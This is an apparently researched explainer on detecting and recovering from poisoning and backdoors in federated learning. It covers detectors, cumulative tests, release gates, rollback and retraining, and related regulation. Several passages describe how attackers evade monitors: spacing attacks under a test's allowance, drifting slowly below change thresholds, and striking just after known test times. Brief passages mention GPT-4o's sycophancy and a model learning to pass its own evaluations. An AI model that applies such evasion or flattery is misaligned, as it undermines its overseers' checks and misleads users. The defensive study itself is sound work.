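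The tests favoured the detector by giving the server the number of malicious participants, so that it could discard exactly that many. The server therefore discards nobody when there is no attack, so the tests give no false-alarm rate for ordinary training. Gabrielli and colleagues say that FLANDERS does not need this number. The server could use a fixed cutoff for the score instead, but these results do not show how well that would work. The models were also far from converged, and the CIFAR-10 model was only 35 per cent accurate even without an attack.

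An attacker who knows the method can make the same prediction as the server and submit a model that matches it. To save computation, the server in the experiments predicted only a random sample of up to 500 parameters. FLANDERS made little difference or helped slightly when attackers had to guess which parameters were sampled, but it lowered accuracy when they knew. In that case, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 25 per cent with plain averaging and 10 per cent with FLANDERS, no better than guessing among ten labels. Gabrielli and colleagues suspect that the detector was discarding honest models and keeping forged ones.

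### When participants rarely return

FLANDERS can predict a participant's model only if that participant also took part in the previous round. In the keyboard example, with 6,500 phones selected from a million each round, about 42 of the selected phones would meet this condition, and with Gboard's timers none would.

For everyone else, the detector measures the distance between the participant's model and the current shared model, which is the size of the update. An attacker who stays under a clipping limit would then look ordinary. Gabrielli and colleagues accept that FLANDERS works no better than simpler filters in large populations of phones, and recommend it for organisations instead.

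The test of random selection used ten participants, two of them malicious. The digit classifier was 92 per cent accurate when all ten took part in every round, 83 per cent with five and 75 per cent with two. Part of this decline is probably unrelated to detection, because the server learned from fewer participants. With two per round, it kept only one model.

A longer memory would help where participants return every few rounds, but not much in Gboard's largest population, where a phone would take part about once in 3,000 rounds on average.

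### False alarms over thousands of rounds

A test with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per round gives about 30 false alarms in 3,000 rounds. Staff who had to investigate each one might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The operator would have to lower the rate to about 0.03 per cent per round to expect only one false alarm over the same period.

Suppose the test score follows a bell curve, and an attacker contributes once every 50 rounds, raising the score by one standard deviation each time. The 1 per cent test catches five or six of the 60 malicious contributions, mixed in with about 29 false alarms. The stricter test misses all 60 in about three runs out of five. The attacker's risk of detection grows with the number of contributions and with their size. If each one raised the score by two standard deviations, even the stricter test would catch about five.

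Testing every update separately produces many false alarms. At 6,500 updates per round, a test that wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest updates would flag about 195,000 of them over the run. That may be acceptable if a filter silently drops them, because the model loses only 1 per cent of its honest data, but nobody could investigate so many alarms. *FedNIA* (2025) removes updates that score more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the average. A limit of one standard deviation flagged too many honest participants and three missed too many malicious ones, so the method uses two. If honest scores followed a bell curve, this would remove about 2.3 per cent of honest updates.

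An operator can instead set one false-alarm rate for a whole run. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated such a test, which gave a false alarm in 4.6 per cent of 500-step runs. When five of the ten participants shifted their parameters from step 250 onwards, the test detected the smallest shift in only 17 per cent of runs and a shift twice as large in 97 per cent. For the larger shift, the alarm came on average about 160 steps after the attack began.

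### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative test adds up a participant's small deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. Xie, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring*, use a standard version:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t - \frac{d}{2}\right)$$

*S_t* is the participant's total after round *t*. *Z_t* measures how unusual the participant's latest update is. For an honest participant, it has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The test subtracts an allowance of *d*/2 each round so that ordinary variation does not build up, and the total never falls below zero.

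With *d* set to 0.5, the alarm limit in the experiment was 3.28. A participant whose updates always scored 1 would add 0.75 per round and cross the limit in the fifth round. A test that judged each round separately, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, would flag only scores above 2.33, so it would never catch this participant.

To calculate *Z_t*, the server first observes 50 rounds that it assumes are free of attacks and learns the main directions in which honest updates vary. It then measures how much of each new update lies outside those directions, ranks the participants and converts the ranks to scores. Five participants trained a digit classifier, and one turned malicious after round 50. The test detected each of three attacks after an average of four to five rounds. A version that used only the size of the updates took about eight rounds for two of the attacks and more than 21 for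 the third, in which the attacker added a little noise to every parameter.

This speed meant accepting more false alarms. Xie and colleagues set the limit to allow one every 30 rounds on average, partly because their model took so long to train. Over 3,000 rounds, that would mean about 100 false alarms, each flagging a particular participant. A higher limit would reduce them but delay detection.

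An attacker can also exploit the allowance by spacing out attacks. Someone who sends an update with a score of 2 every tenth round and behaves honestly otherwise averages 0.2 per round, which is below the allowance of 0.25, so the total tends to fall back to zero between attacks.

An honest participant can also cross the limit if its data changes. If a hospital opens a children's ward and its updates begin to score 0.5 on average, its total grows by about 0.25 per round and crosses the limit after about 14 rounds. Ranking the participants cancels changes that affect all of them equally, but not changes at one hospital. Xie and colleagues assume that all participants have similar data, and they call this a major limitation. The server could keep updating its baseline for each participant, but a slow attacker could then shift that baseline too.

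### The model itself

An operator can also monitor the shared model's errors for changes, without examining any participant. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to these changes. If a group supplies 1 per cent of the test examples and accuracy for that group falls from 90 to 60 per cent, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. The sparse attacks in *STAIN-FL* caused a larger loss, but normal variation would have hidden even that.

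Measuring accuracy separately for each group and label reveals such a fall, but results for small groups are noisy. With 100 test examples and 90 per cent accuracy, chance alone typically moves the result by about 3 percentage points. If the operator tracks 200 groups with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate for each, it can expect two false alarms each time it tests the model.

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that participants run these tests on their own data. After each round, ten randomly chosen participants receive the new model and a series of earlier ones. Each participant measures how often each model misses each label and how often it assigns that label wrongly. If these error rates change much more with the new model than they did between recent versions, the participant votes to reject it. If five or more participants vote to reject the new model, the server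 returns to the previous version.

The researchers tested the method on models that had already stabilised, using an attacker who planted a backdoor with one enlarged update. When participants compared the new model with about 20 earlier versions, they caught every attack. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean rounds on CIFAR-10 and none on a handwriting dataset. When the server ran the test alone on its own small dataset, it wrongly rejected 11 to 19 per cent of clean rounds on CIFAR-10. Participants did better because their data were more varied, which also makes it harder for an attacker to predict what they will notice.

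Rejecting 3 per cent of clean rounds would waste about 90 rounds in 3,000, which an operator could probably accept. The rate was zero on handwriting, but each setting included only about 140 clean rounds, so the true rate could be as high as 2 per cent.

A backdoor that grows slowly is harder to detect, and Andreina and colleagues did not test one. If a backdoor raises the error for one label by 0.01 percentage points per round, no single change stands out, and each accepted version becomes part of the standard for the next. After 300 rounds, the error has risen by 3 percentage points. Comparing the model with the last version the operator fully tested would reveal this rise, but it would also show 300 rounds of honest change. If the backdoor affects only inputs that no tester has, these measurements may not change at all.

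### What privacy protections hide

Most of these methods need information that federated learning is designed to keep from the server. Secure aggregation hides individual updates, and anonymous participation prevents the server from linking a phone's contributions across rounds.

| Method | Needs single updates | Needs to recognise returning participants |
|---|---|---|
| Size and direction of updates | Yes | No |
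| FLANDERS | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative test of updates | Yes | Yes |
| Errors by label (*BaFFLe*) | No | No |

Operators have good reasons for hiding this information. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that a curious server could learn about participants' data from the models it collects for detection. A hospital consortium might accept that risk under a contract, but the users of a keyboard app have no such agreement with one another and little say in who inspects their updates.

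Monitoring the model avoids the conflict. The server can reject a bad round, but it cannot tell which of the 6,500 phones caused it, so the same phones can try again.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A server can enforce a size limit on updates without seeing them. Each participant sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its update is within the limit without revealing anything else about it.

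Early methods for proving that an encrypted update stayed within a limit on its overall size required large uploads. In *RoFL* (2021), a participant training a model with 262,000 parameters had to upload 75 megabytes, 72 times as much as without encryption or proofs. At that rate, 6,500 phones would upload nearly 490 gigabytes per round. *PINE* (2023) instead splits each update among several servers, which check its overall size together, though none of them can read the update alone.

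Later systems close some of the loopholes. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server and limits the overall size of an update and its largest value. The proofs in *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) apply directly to the encrypted update that the server adds up, so a participant cannot prove one update and submit another. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) ties each proof to a particular training round, so an attacker cannot reuse an old proof.

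These proofs make clipping enforceable, but they don't check an update's direction. An attacker who builds a backdoor from many small updates can still prove that each one is within the size limit.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests that phones could attest to more than an update's size, for instance that the phone computed the update by training correctly on pictures taken by its own camera. This would rule out invented updates and downloaded images, but an attacker could still photograph a misleading scene.

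### Monitoring inside protected servers

Google's protected servers could ease the conflict, because their programs can examine uploads that no employee can read. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes programs that already limit how much each device can contribute to a total. A similar program could compare updates or keep a cumulative score for each phone.

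The rules that protect users would constrain any such detector. Each upload carries a list of the only programs that may process it, so the operator cannot run a new test on old uploads. The operator also publishes the programs' code so that outsiders can check it. An attacker could therefore study a detector and practise against it, much as the informed attackers did with FLANDERS. Secret random choices made inside the hardware, such as which parameters to examine, would make this harder.

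The system allows some secret code, but that code may process only one person's data at a time and must erase everything before moving on to the next person. A secret detector could therefore check a single upload for suspicious content, but could not compare it with other people's uploads or with the same person's earlier ones. Those comparisons would have to run in the public part of the program.

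Results that leave the hardware normally must also satisfy differential privacy. The program could exclude a suspicious phone from training, but it could not simply identify that phone to staff. They might learn only roughly how many phones were excluded, which could reveal a large attack but probably not one by a handful of phones.

Someone who controls the server could also tamper with records kept over many rounds by restoring an old copy of the program's memory, erasing what it had learned since. In *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, Takagi and Hasegawa (2025) propose that randomly chosen participants check in every round that the stored history is current. With suitable settings, a forged history would have about a one in 100 million chance of passing. They designed this to protect users from a dishonest operator, and the history records when devices took part,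 not how suspicious their updates were. An operator could store suspicion scores in the same way, but only if the program could recognise a returning phone. An attacker could still avoid being recognised by using new devices or fake identities.

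## Testing again before release, retraining and rolling back

If an operator releases only snapshots that pass testing, an attacker who changes the model during training and evades monitoring must also get the changed model past the tests before it reaches users.

### The model in training and the model in use

Xu and colleagues report that Google typically tests and deploys a keyboard model after several thousand rounds of training, though the runs they list lasted from 430 to 3,600 rounds. A backdoor that appears and fades between releases therefore harms nobody.

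In the keyboard example, if honest training removes 1 per cent of the malicious effect per round, about 95 per cent of the effect left in the final model comes from the last 300 rounds, which include about 195 of the attacker's 1,950 contributions. If honest training removes only 0.01 per cent per round, even the earliest contributions keep about three-quarters of their effect.

An attacker may not know when training will end, because the operator decides when to stop based on how useful the model is. Google's Spanish model was already good at suggesting next words by round 1,240, but training continued to round 1,900 because a feature that completes longer phrases kept improving. The extra 660 rounds would have let an attacker make about 50% more contributions.

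The claim that an attacker always has another chance therefore holds for the model in training, but someone attacking the keyboard's model gets only one chance per release to affect users. Cursor can release a coding model every five hours, which would give an attacker about 1,750 chances a year. A recommender that copies new parameters to its serving machines within minutes has almost no gap between training and release, so the claim is nearly true for its users as well.

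Frequent releases do not necessarily give an attacker a better chance of getting a backdoor past the tests. If the attacker puts the same backdoor in every candidate, the tests will probably catch it every time if they include its trigger and miss it every time if they don't. If the results were instead independent, and the tests caught 90 per cent of backdoored candidates, at least one of five would get through 41 per cent of the time.

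### A release gate, step by step

The operator first freezes a release candidate by copying the model's parameters and recording a digital fingerprint of the copy. Training can continue on the original. Without a frozen copy, users would receive a different model from the one staff tested.

Staff then compare the candidate with the last accepted version on two data sets. A fixed set makes results comparable between releases. A fresh set covers new words and habits that the fixed set cannot contain, but if its examples come from participants, attackers may have supplied some of them.

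Both models should answer the same examples. Suppose each is about 90 per cent accurate on 10,000 examples. If each model had separate examples, their scores would typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance alone. If they share the examples, and one model is right and the other wrong on 200 of them, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.14 points. A real loss of half a point would then be easy to distinguish from chance.

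Next, testers look for hidden behaviour. They can try triggers from known attacks, as well as rare words and names. They can also test inputs from small groups of users separately, because an overall average would hide those groups' results.

A candidate model that passes testing goes to a small share of users. Google's trials measure how often users pick a suggestion, how often a suggestion matches what they go on to type, how often they correct words and how fast they type. Jackson and colleagues report that in Cursor's trial of its Composer model, users kept the model's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

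These trials would probably reveal a serious loss of general accuracy but miss a backdoor. If one user in 100,000 types the trigger phrase in a given week, a week's trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10 per cent chance of including anyone who types it. Untargeted poisoning could also pass if it did little damage. Google launched a US English model although users picked its suggestions 0.30 per cent less often than its predecessor's, which was reasonable because the new model had a privacy guarantee that the old one lacked.

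If the trial goes well, the operator releases the candidate to more users. If not, the operator withdraws it and returns the trial users to the last accepted version.

A model can pass all of these steps and still be bad for its users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after widespread complaints that it flattered people and even supported their delusions (VentureBeat, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, 2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). OpenAI said that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the few users in its trial had seemed to like the model. It thought training on user feedback had probably made the flattery worse. OpenAI did not blame an attacker, but the case shows that a harmful change can pass a trial if people enjoy it.

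### Why clean accuracy misses a backdoor

Accuracy on clean inputs cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger the tester does not know, and a larger test set helps only if it contains the trigger. If one natural input in a million contains the trigger, a random test set of 100,000 inputs has about a 10 per cent chance of including such an input. Even then, testers would probably take the model's mistake for an ordinary error.

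Guessing the trigger is hardly practical. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, in *Never Too Late* (2022), used a nine-pixel pattern in 28-by-28-pixel images, and there are about 3 × 10^20 ways to choose nine pixels from such an image. Some methods search a finished model for signs of a backdoor instead. But *FedRecover* points out that one of them assumes a clean set of training data, which a federated server usually lacks.

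A backdoor may still have side effects that show up on clean data. Andreina and colleagues use these in *BaFFLe*, where participants vote on each new model. In the experiments, the testers had no backdoor inputs, but they could detect attacks because replacing the model in one step also changed its errors on ordinary images.

How many attacks they caught depended heavily on how many earlier versions they compared with the new model. The next table gives the range when only participants voted, across three ways of splitting the data between participants and the server.

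| Earlier versions compared | Attacks missed, CIFAR-10 | Attacks missed, handwriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 100% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–10% |

Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results. An operator would have to simulate attacks on its own model to find a suitable number, and a real attack might differ from the simulated ones. The handwriting attack was also unusually easy to notice, because it made the model mislabel a whole class of characters.

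In a harder test, the attackers knew how the defence worked and adjusted their updates so that the attack changed no errors on their own clean data. Participants missed 11 per cent of these attacks in one of the three settings and none in the other two. When the server also voted, the defence missed none.

Malicious participants can also become testers and vote dishonestly. Andreina and colleagues calculate that the vote tolerates three malicious testers out of ten even if half of the honest testers misjudge the model. If 10 per cent of all participants were malicious, ten randomly chosen testers would include four or more attackers in about 1.3 per cent of rounds, or about 38 in 3,000. If only 0.01 per cent were malicious, this would practically never happen.

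Each tester had to download about 200 megabytes of earlier models, which compression could reduce to about 20. An operator could avoid most of this downloading by holding the vote only before a release. But versions from different releases differ more than versions from consecutive rounds, so the testers would find it harder to tell an attack from what the model learned from honest participants.

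### How often to test

When a model keeps learning in service, the interval between tests determines how long a bad version stays in use. Suppose the model turns bad at a random moment, tests take place at intervals of length *I*, and each test notices the problem with probability *d*. The bad version then stays in use for this long on average:

$$I\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If daily tests always detect the backdoor (*d* = 1), the average time to detection is 12 hours. If they detect it half the time (*d* = 0.5), the average is 36 hours. If they cannot detect it (*d* = 0), testing more often does not help.

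More frequent tests also cost more. If a test that always works costs *c*, a bad model does harm worth *h* per hour, and the model turns bad *r* times per hour on average, the cheapest interval is

$$I = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}$$

For example, if a test costs $100, a bad model does $1,000 of harm per hour and the model turns bad once every 1,000 hours, the operator should test about every 14 hours. If the harm were four times as great, the best interval would be half as long. The formula assumes that attackers do not know the timetable. An attacker who knows it can act just after a test and keep the bad version in use for the whole interval, so operators have a reason to vary the timing.

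An operator can run a full test whenever the model has changed by more than a set amount, rather than on a timetable. This means fewer tests when the model is changing little, and it catches sudden changes early. However, if the operator measures change from one version to the next, an attacker can stay below the limit by changing the model slowly.

Suppose honest training moves the model one unit per version in random directions, while an attacker adds a tenth of a unit per version, always in the same direction. Consecutive versions then differ by about 1.005 units instead of 1, which is too small a change to trigger an alarm. The difference becomes obvious if the operator measures from a fixed accepted version instead. After 400 versions, the model would be about 45 units from that version, compared with about 20 under honest training alone.

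An even slower attacker could escape this measurement too. Adding a hundredth of a unit per version would bring the total to only 20.4 units, and a small change to the right weights may be enough for a backdoor. Updates from honest participants can also move the model in one direction for a long time, as when a new dialect spreads among a keyboard's users, so comparing against a fixed reference will cause some false alarms.

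After each alarm, the operator tests the model and, if it passes, adopts it as the new reference. If the test misses a backdoor that is still growing, the new reference will contain it. Operators can reduce this risk by also comparing the model with several older accepted versions, and by limiting the time between full tests even when no alarm sounds.

### Returning to an earlier version

An operator who discovers a backdoor can choose between several remedies, but only if the server has kept the necessary records.

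| Remedy | What the server needs | Honest learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Saved versions and their test results | Everything learned since that version |
| Subtract suspects' updates, as Zeng and colleagues propose | One input that triggers the backdoor, every round's model, every update and its sender | Updates from wrongly suspected participants, and some general accuracy |
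| Retrain without suspects | A list of suspects | Data from everyone on the list |
| Retrain with estimated updates, as in *FedRecover* | A list of suspects, every round's model, every update and its sender | Data from everyone on the list |

The quickest remedy is to roll back to an earlier version, which users can have almost at once. But the operator must also repair the model in training, or the next snapshot will contain the same backdoor.

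Finding a clean version to resume from may be impossible. *FedRecover* notes that the server does not know which round the attack began in. In the keyboard example, a malicious contribution almost certainly arrives within the first ten rounds, so almost every saved version includes some of the attacker's changes. A version in which the backdoor does not yet work may be safe to use, but if training resumes from it, the attacker has less left to do. The same participants can also attack again unless the server excludes them.

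### Tracing the attackers

Zeng and colleagues trace attackers from a single input that triggered the backdoor, such as an image with the attacker's mark. The server runs this input through the shared model from each past round and compares the output with the released model's. A sudden jump in similarity from one round to the next suggests an attack. The server uses three anomaly detectors to find these jumps and flags a round if at least two of them detect one. Similarity alone does not show when the attack took place, because models trained after an attack tend to inherit the backdoor.

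The server then counts how often each participant took part in the flagged rounds and treats those who appear repeatedly as suspects. Finally, it subtracts their updates from the released model:

$$\hat{w} = w_T - \sum_{t \in T_a} \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k \in A_t} \Delta w_k^t$$

*w_T* is the released model, *T_a* is the set of flagged rounds and *A_t* is the set of suspects who took part in round *t*. *Δw* is a suspect's update. The server divides it by *m*, the number of participants in the round, because averaging divided each update by *m* during training. The server can also rescale the result to bring it closer to a model trained only by honest participants.

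The experiments used pictures of digits and clothing, and the server selected ten of the 100 participants in each round. Attackers alternated between honest and malicious behaviour to avoid detection. When they attacked in five rounds, about 85 per cent of the rounds the server flagged were real attacks, but it flagged only about 60 per cent of the attack rounds. When they attacked in 12 rounds, it flagged between 35 and 48 per cent of them. The later attacks changed the model's output very little because the backdoor was already well established.

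Identifying the attackers was less reliable than identifying the rounds they attacked. With three attackers among the 100 participants, between 31 and 37 per cent of suspects were innocent. Zeng and colleagues reason that attackers are at least five times as likely as honest participants to appear in any attack round, so someone who appears in two is 25 times as likely to be an attacker. This reasoning ignores how few attackers there are. With 97 honest participants and three attackers, a ratio of 25 gives only about a 44 per cent chance that the suspect is guilty. A third appearance would raise it to about 79 per cent.

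The method would work badly for a keyboard. If each round selected 6,500 of a million phones, about 1,800 honest phones would take part in at least two of any ten attack rounds by chance. They would far outnumber the attacker's 100 phones, even if the server could recognise every phone and had identified all ten rounds correctly. Google's timers would prevent most of these repeat appearances, but they would also stop the attacker's phones from appearing twice.

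Subtracting the suspects' updates removed most of the backdoor. Its success rate fell from 98 to 6 per cent on digits and from 99.5 to 8 per cent on clothing, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.6 and 5.3 percentage points. When the attackers had divided the trigger among themselves, the backdoor still worked 18 to 19 per cent of the time. Subtraction is also inexact, because honest participants computed their later updates from a model that still contained the backdoor.

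### Retraining without the suspects

Training a new model from the start avoids that problem, but honest participants have to repeat all their work. *FedRecover* reduces the work by having the server estimate most of their updates from the original run. It estimates participant *i*'s update in round *t* as

$$\hat{g}_t^i = \bar{g}_t^i + H_t^i\,(\hat{w}_t - \bar{w}_t)$$

Here *ḡ* is the update the participant originally sent, *w̄* is the shared model at that time and *ŵ* is the new model. *H* describes how the participant's update changes as the model changes, and the server approximates it from recent rounds. For example, a participant might have sent an update of 0.04 when a parameter was 0.50. If *H* is 0.5 and the parameter is now 0.52, the server estimates an update of 0.05.

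Errors in these estimates could add up, so participants compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that and in the last five. They also compute one whenever an estimate is suspiciously large. In a run of 2,000 rounds, the fixed part of this schedule requires about 222 real updates from each participant, 89 per cent fewer than computing one every round.

In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants had planted a backdoor that worked every time. Full retraining and *FedRecover* both reduced its success rate to 1 per cent, and the resulting models each misread 7 per cent of ordinary digits. *FedRecover* saved participants 88 per cent of the work that full retraining required. Reusing the old updates without any new ones produced a model that did little better than guessing.

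The server can recover the model with an imperfect list of attackers. In tests with untargeted poisoning, *FedRecover* was about as accurate as full retraining even when the list omitted some attackers or included honest participants. It did worse only with plain averaging, when at least 40 per cent of the attackers had escaped detection. Attackers missing from the list can attack again whenever the server requests real updates, which it rarely does during recovery. In continuous training, ordinary rounds resume after recovery, and the remaining attackers can start rebuilding the backdoor.

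*FedRecover* estimates that the stored history would take up 100 terabytes for a million participants who each take part in 100 rounds of training a small image model. Google's smallest keyboard models have 2.4 million parameters, so each update takes about 10 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and the 19.5 million updates from a 3,000-round run would need roughly 190 terabytes. Google could store that much, but secure aggregation would prevent it from recording individual updates. Keeping them would also create a large collection of sensitive data that someone might later steal.

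Google's newer system may make retraining easier. An approved program could exclude suspicious uploads and repeat the training without involving the phones, if the rules attached to the uploads allowed it and the decryption keys had not expired.

### Safety tests that expire

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that safety evaluations go out of date when a model keeps learning after deployment. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes a test for refusing to write malicious software. Some users, many with legitimate reasons, object when it refuses, and it learns from their reactions to refuse less often. After months of this, the original test result no longer describes the assistant. The example involves no attacker, but a group of users who objected every day could speed up the change.

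The Oxford initiative suggests four responses:

- Regulators could limit how far a deployed model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic new evaluation beyond that limit.
- Developers could keep detailed logs of what the model learned in service.
- They could separate the parts of a model that encode safety behaviour from the parts that keep learning.
- Certification could become continuous, with regulators able to observe the model's behaviour in real time.

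The drift limit would make slow attacks harder because it uses a fixed reference. Logs would help with tracing, but they raise the same privacy problem as stored updates. The initiative acknowledges that none of these ideas is fully developed. It also warns that a model learning from its own evaluations may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), agree that testing after every change would be ideal, but consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that change often and adapt separately to each user. They propose testing how a system develops instead. Before release, evaluators would put it through long simulated histories, some with ordinary users and some with attackers. They would test the system at intervals with learning switched off, which would keep it from learning from the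 tests.

A monitor trained on the results would predict how the system will change once people use it. If the system's behaviour became hard to predict, a "circuit-breaker" would pause learning or return the system to an earlier state.

Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that prediction may fail. Tiny differences in early experience could lead to very different behaviour later, much as small measurement errors ruin long-range weather forecasts. A system might also have harmful states that only a rare sequence of inputs can reach. A simulation can reveal such a state by reaching it, but safe results can't prove that none exist, however many simulations are run. An attacker can search for these sequences, so simulations of ordinary use are a poor guide. No experiments have yet shown that the proposal works for systems whose weights change after deployment.

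Both arguments apply more to recommenders that keep learning while they serve users than to Google's keyboard or Cursor. As of January 2026, the Oxford initiative thought the most advanced general-purpose models were still fairly far from continual learning at scale. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* predicts that regular weight updates will take hold first in busy services with clear feedback, and lists poisoning, repeat testing and rollback among the problems companies must solve beforehand.

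### Legal duties to test again

According to the Oxford initiative, current rules, including the European Union's AI Act, assume a clear line between development and deployment. But the Act makes some provision for systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Changes through continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

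A backdoor would presumably fall outside any such plan, but the rule could help only if the provider discovered the backdoor. Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to have measures against data poisoning where appropriate. These duties cover uses such as sorting job applications and assessing people's credit, but the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include suggesting words on a keyboard.

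US law takes a similar approach to medical devices. Since 2022, it has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. In its guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to explain in the plan how they will test the changes. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite researchers who want regulators to go further by monitoring devices after approval and running standard tests on them while the devices learn.
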